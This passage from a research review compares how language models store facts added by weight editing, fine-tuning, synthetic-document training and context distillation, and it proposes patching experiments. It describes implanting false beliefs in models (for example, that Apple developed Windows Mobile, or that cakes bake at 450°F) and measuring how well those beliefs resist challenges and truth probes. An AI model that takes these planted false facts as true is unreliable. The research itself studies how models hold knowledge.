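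These results suggest that fine-tuning does more than separately link whole questions to their answers, because moving the vector for one name helps so much with a new question. Distilled facts might behave the same way, or they might be easier to use, because a teacher's probabilities across varied sentences can keep training the student after it has learned the direct answer. Dai and colleagues didn't test this.

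### How edited facts survive later training

Another way to compare storage is to train a model on something unrelated and see which facts remain. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, did this with 50 edited facts and 100 facts that GPT-2 XL already knew. They edited the model with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of one layer, or MALMEN, which uses a separately trained network to calculate changes to the weights. They then fine-tuned it on web text, other CounterFact facts, film reviews or instructions, leaving out texts that shared keywords with the tested facts.

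Edited facts generally survived later training less well than original ones. Editing lowered accuracy on the original facts from 100% to about 80%, but later training hardly changed that figure. In one example, ROME edited the model to name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5.

| Stage | Probability of "Apple" |
|---|---|
| After the edit | 99.2% |
| After 0.4 passes through the web text | 29.7% |
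| After 0.8 passes | 12.6% |
| After 1.2 passes | 4.9% |

After two passes, "Intel" was the most probable answer, at 24.7%, so high confidence immediately after an edit doesn't reliably predict how long the edit will last. The true answer, "Microsoft", didn't return to the top three. Wen and Zhang see this as a sign that ROME is good at erasing old knowledge, but Holmov and colleagues recovered most old answers by deleting some of the edited layer's weights, which suggests that an old answer can be recoverable even when it is still improbable.

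Retention also depended on the method and the later training. Facts edited with MALMEN survived about as well as original facts after three of the four kinds of training, but did worse when the model trained on other CounterFact facts. ROME's edits held up best in that case, perhaps because the new training text had the same format as the edits.

Further tests suggest that facts edited into one layer are unusually vulnerable to training at that layer. When the researchers trained only five neighbouring layers, edited facts were least stable if those layers were centred on the edited one. The original facts were about equally stable whichever five layers were trained. When training changed only the layers above 40 in GPT-2 XL, which has 48, edited facts survived as well as original ones. Wen and Zhang suggest that original facts are spread over more layers.

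An important confound in this comparison, though, is that the edited facts were false and came from a single wording, whereas the original ones were mostly true and had probably appeared in many training documents. Location may therefore explain only part of the difference. Teaching models true but unfamiliar facts, some from one wording and others from many, would help to separate these causes. It would also be a useful test of context distillation, which can change many layers and use varied sentences. If distilled facts survived unrelated training as well as old ones, that would be evidence that they are stored like facts learned in pretraining, though separate links might also survive if they had been trained enough.

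### Synthetic documents as another kind of training

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared training on thousands of invented documents with prompting and AlphaEdit. They tested 24 false facts, mainly on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

The invented documents included news articles, textbooks and academic papers. Another model wrote them from a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, then criticised and revised them. For each fact, the researchers trained LoRA weights to predict the next word in 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

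This is ordinary fine-tuning, so the model learns to predict the documents' actual words, whereas in context distillation it learns to match a prompted teacher's probabilities. A different model wrote the documents, with instructions to reinforce the fact. The two methods would be more alike if a prompted copy of the student had written them. The amount of training text also differs greatly, since Padmanabhan and colleagues used five short continuations for each new entity.

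Slocum and colleagues asked the model questions that depended on a fact without stating it. For the baking temperature, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. Both prompting and training on documents led the model to use most of the facts, though the most implausible ones were harder. AlphaEdit did badly, even though the researchers had turned every clause of the description into a separate edit. Adding rewordings didn't consistently help.

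When the researchers challenged the model, the prompted version often abandoned the false fact, while the version trained on documents usually kept it. The researchers told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the fact for four turns. The facts that the document-trained model gave up were mainly ones that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity.

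Challenges like these would be a good test for distilled facts. The student should give up the fact under pressure about as often as its teacher if distillation recreates the prompt's effect, and less often if distillation stores the fact as pretraining does. Existing results hint at a difference between distillation and document training. Gao and colleagues' Qwen3-32B student, trained only on answers, often rejected false facts when it reasoned in writing. Slocum and colleagues found that up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning hardly changed the same model's answers after document training. But Slocum and colleagues asked about the false facts themselves rather than asking multi-hop questions, and the two studies used very different amounts of training.

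They also trained probes, simple classifiers that separate true from false statements using a model's internal vectors. On most facts, standard probes classified the false statement as true after either prompting or document training. This doesn't show that the model retrieves the fact in the same way in both cases, because a probe detects only whatever separates the two groups of statements. The model's different responses to challenges suggest that the two methods don't lead to the same representation.

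In a stricter experiment, the researchers trained a smaller Llama model on 20 false and 20 true facts, and also included 20 topics it had not been trained on. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. The probes still picked out most of the false facts added with documents, but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training. As the researchers point out, a detectable difference doesn't prove that the model treats a statement as false. It might reflect unusual wording in the synthetic documents.

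Two further results may help explain why AlphaEdit did badly. When the researchers replaced the varied documents with rewordings of the description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. This fits the idea that narrow training can leave a model with answers it can't use elsewhere. The researchers also limited the LoRA weights to rank one, which worked poorly after one pass through the documents but well after ten. Low rank alone therefore doesn't prevent a model from using a new fact widely. The choice of training text and the length of training seem to matter more.

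### The missing causal test

No published work appears to test causally how a model retrieves a fact learned through context distillation. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) runs a similar kind of test by repeating a patching experiment on distilled student models, but its aim is to transfer known mechanisms from one model to another, not to teach facts from a prompt.

In a direct test, an experimenter could ask the student "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?", save its vector at "Tower", and insert that vector at the same layer in the original model, which hasn't learned the new fact. If the original model then answers "Italy", the vector carries information about the move. The experimenter could then repeat this with the teacher's vector at "Tower" in the question. If both vectors work at the same layers, and on the same questions the student wasn't trained on, that would support the idea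 that distillation recreates the prompt's effect.

The Colosseum could provide the comparison with pretraining, since the original model already knows that it is in Rome. *Deeper Insights Without Updates* (2024) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" to explain activation patching. Inserting the Colosseum's vector at "Tower" would show at which layers a fact learned in pretraining can supply the answer. The vector would also carry other facts about the Colosseum, so questions about location would be the fairest test. If the vectors from the student, the teacher and the Colosseum all worked at the same layers, recreation and pretraining-like storage might be equivalent from those layers on.

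If the student learned separate links, inserting its vector at "Tower" would do little, but inserting its vector at the end of the question could still produce the answer. The vector at "Tower" doesn't depend on the words that follow, so a link that depends on the whole question can only take effect at a later token.

The experiment can also be run in reverse, by replacing the student's vector at "Tower" with the original model's. This should remove the new answer if the student stores the fact under that name. The same replacement might not change the teacher's answer, since attention at the end of the question can still retrieve "Rome" from the prompt. The experimenter would also insert vectors from students that had learned unrelated facts, to rule out effects caused by inserting any new vector.

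Hao and colleagues' invented names would make it easy to rule out earlier knowledge, but their dataset has no two facts that a question could combine. A second fact about Cour, such as a home town, would let researchers ask for the home town of Sne's coach and then trace how the student finds the answer.
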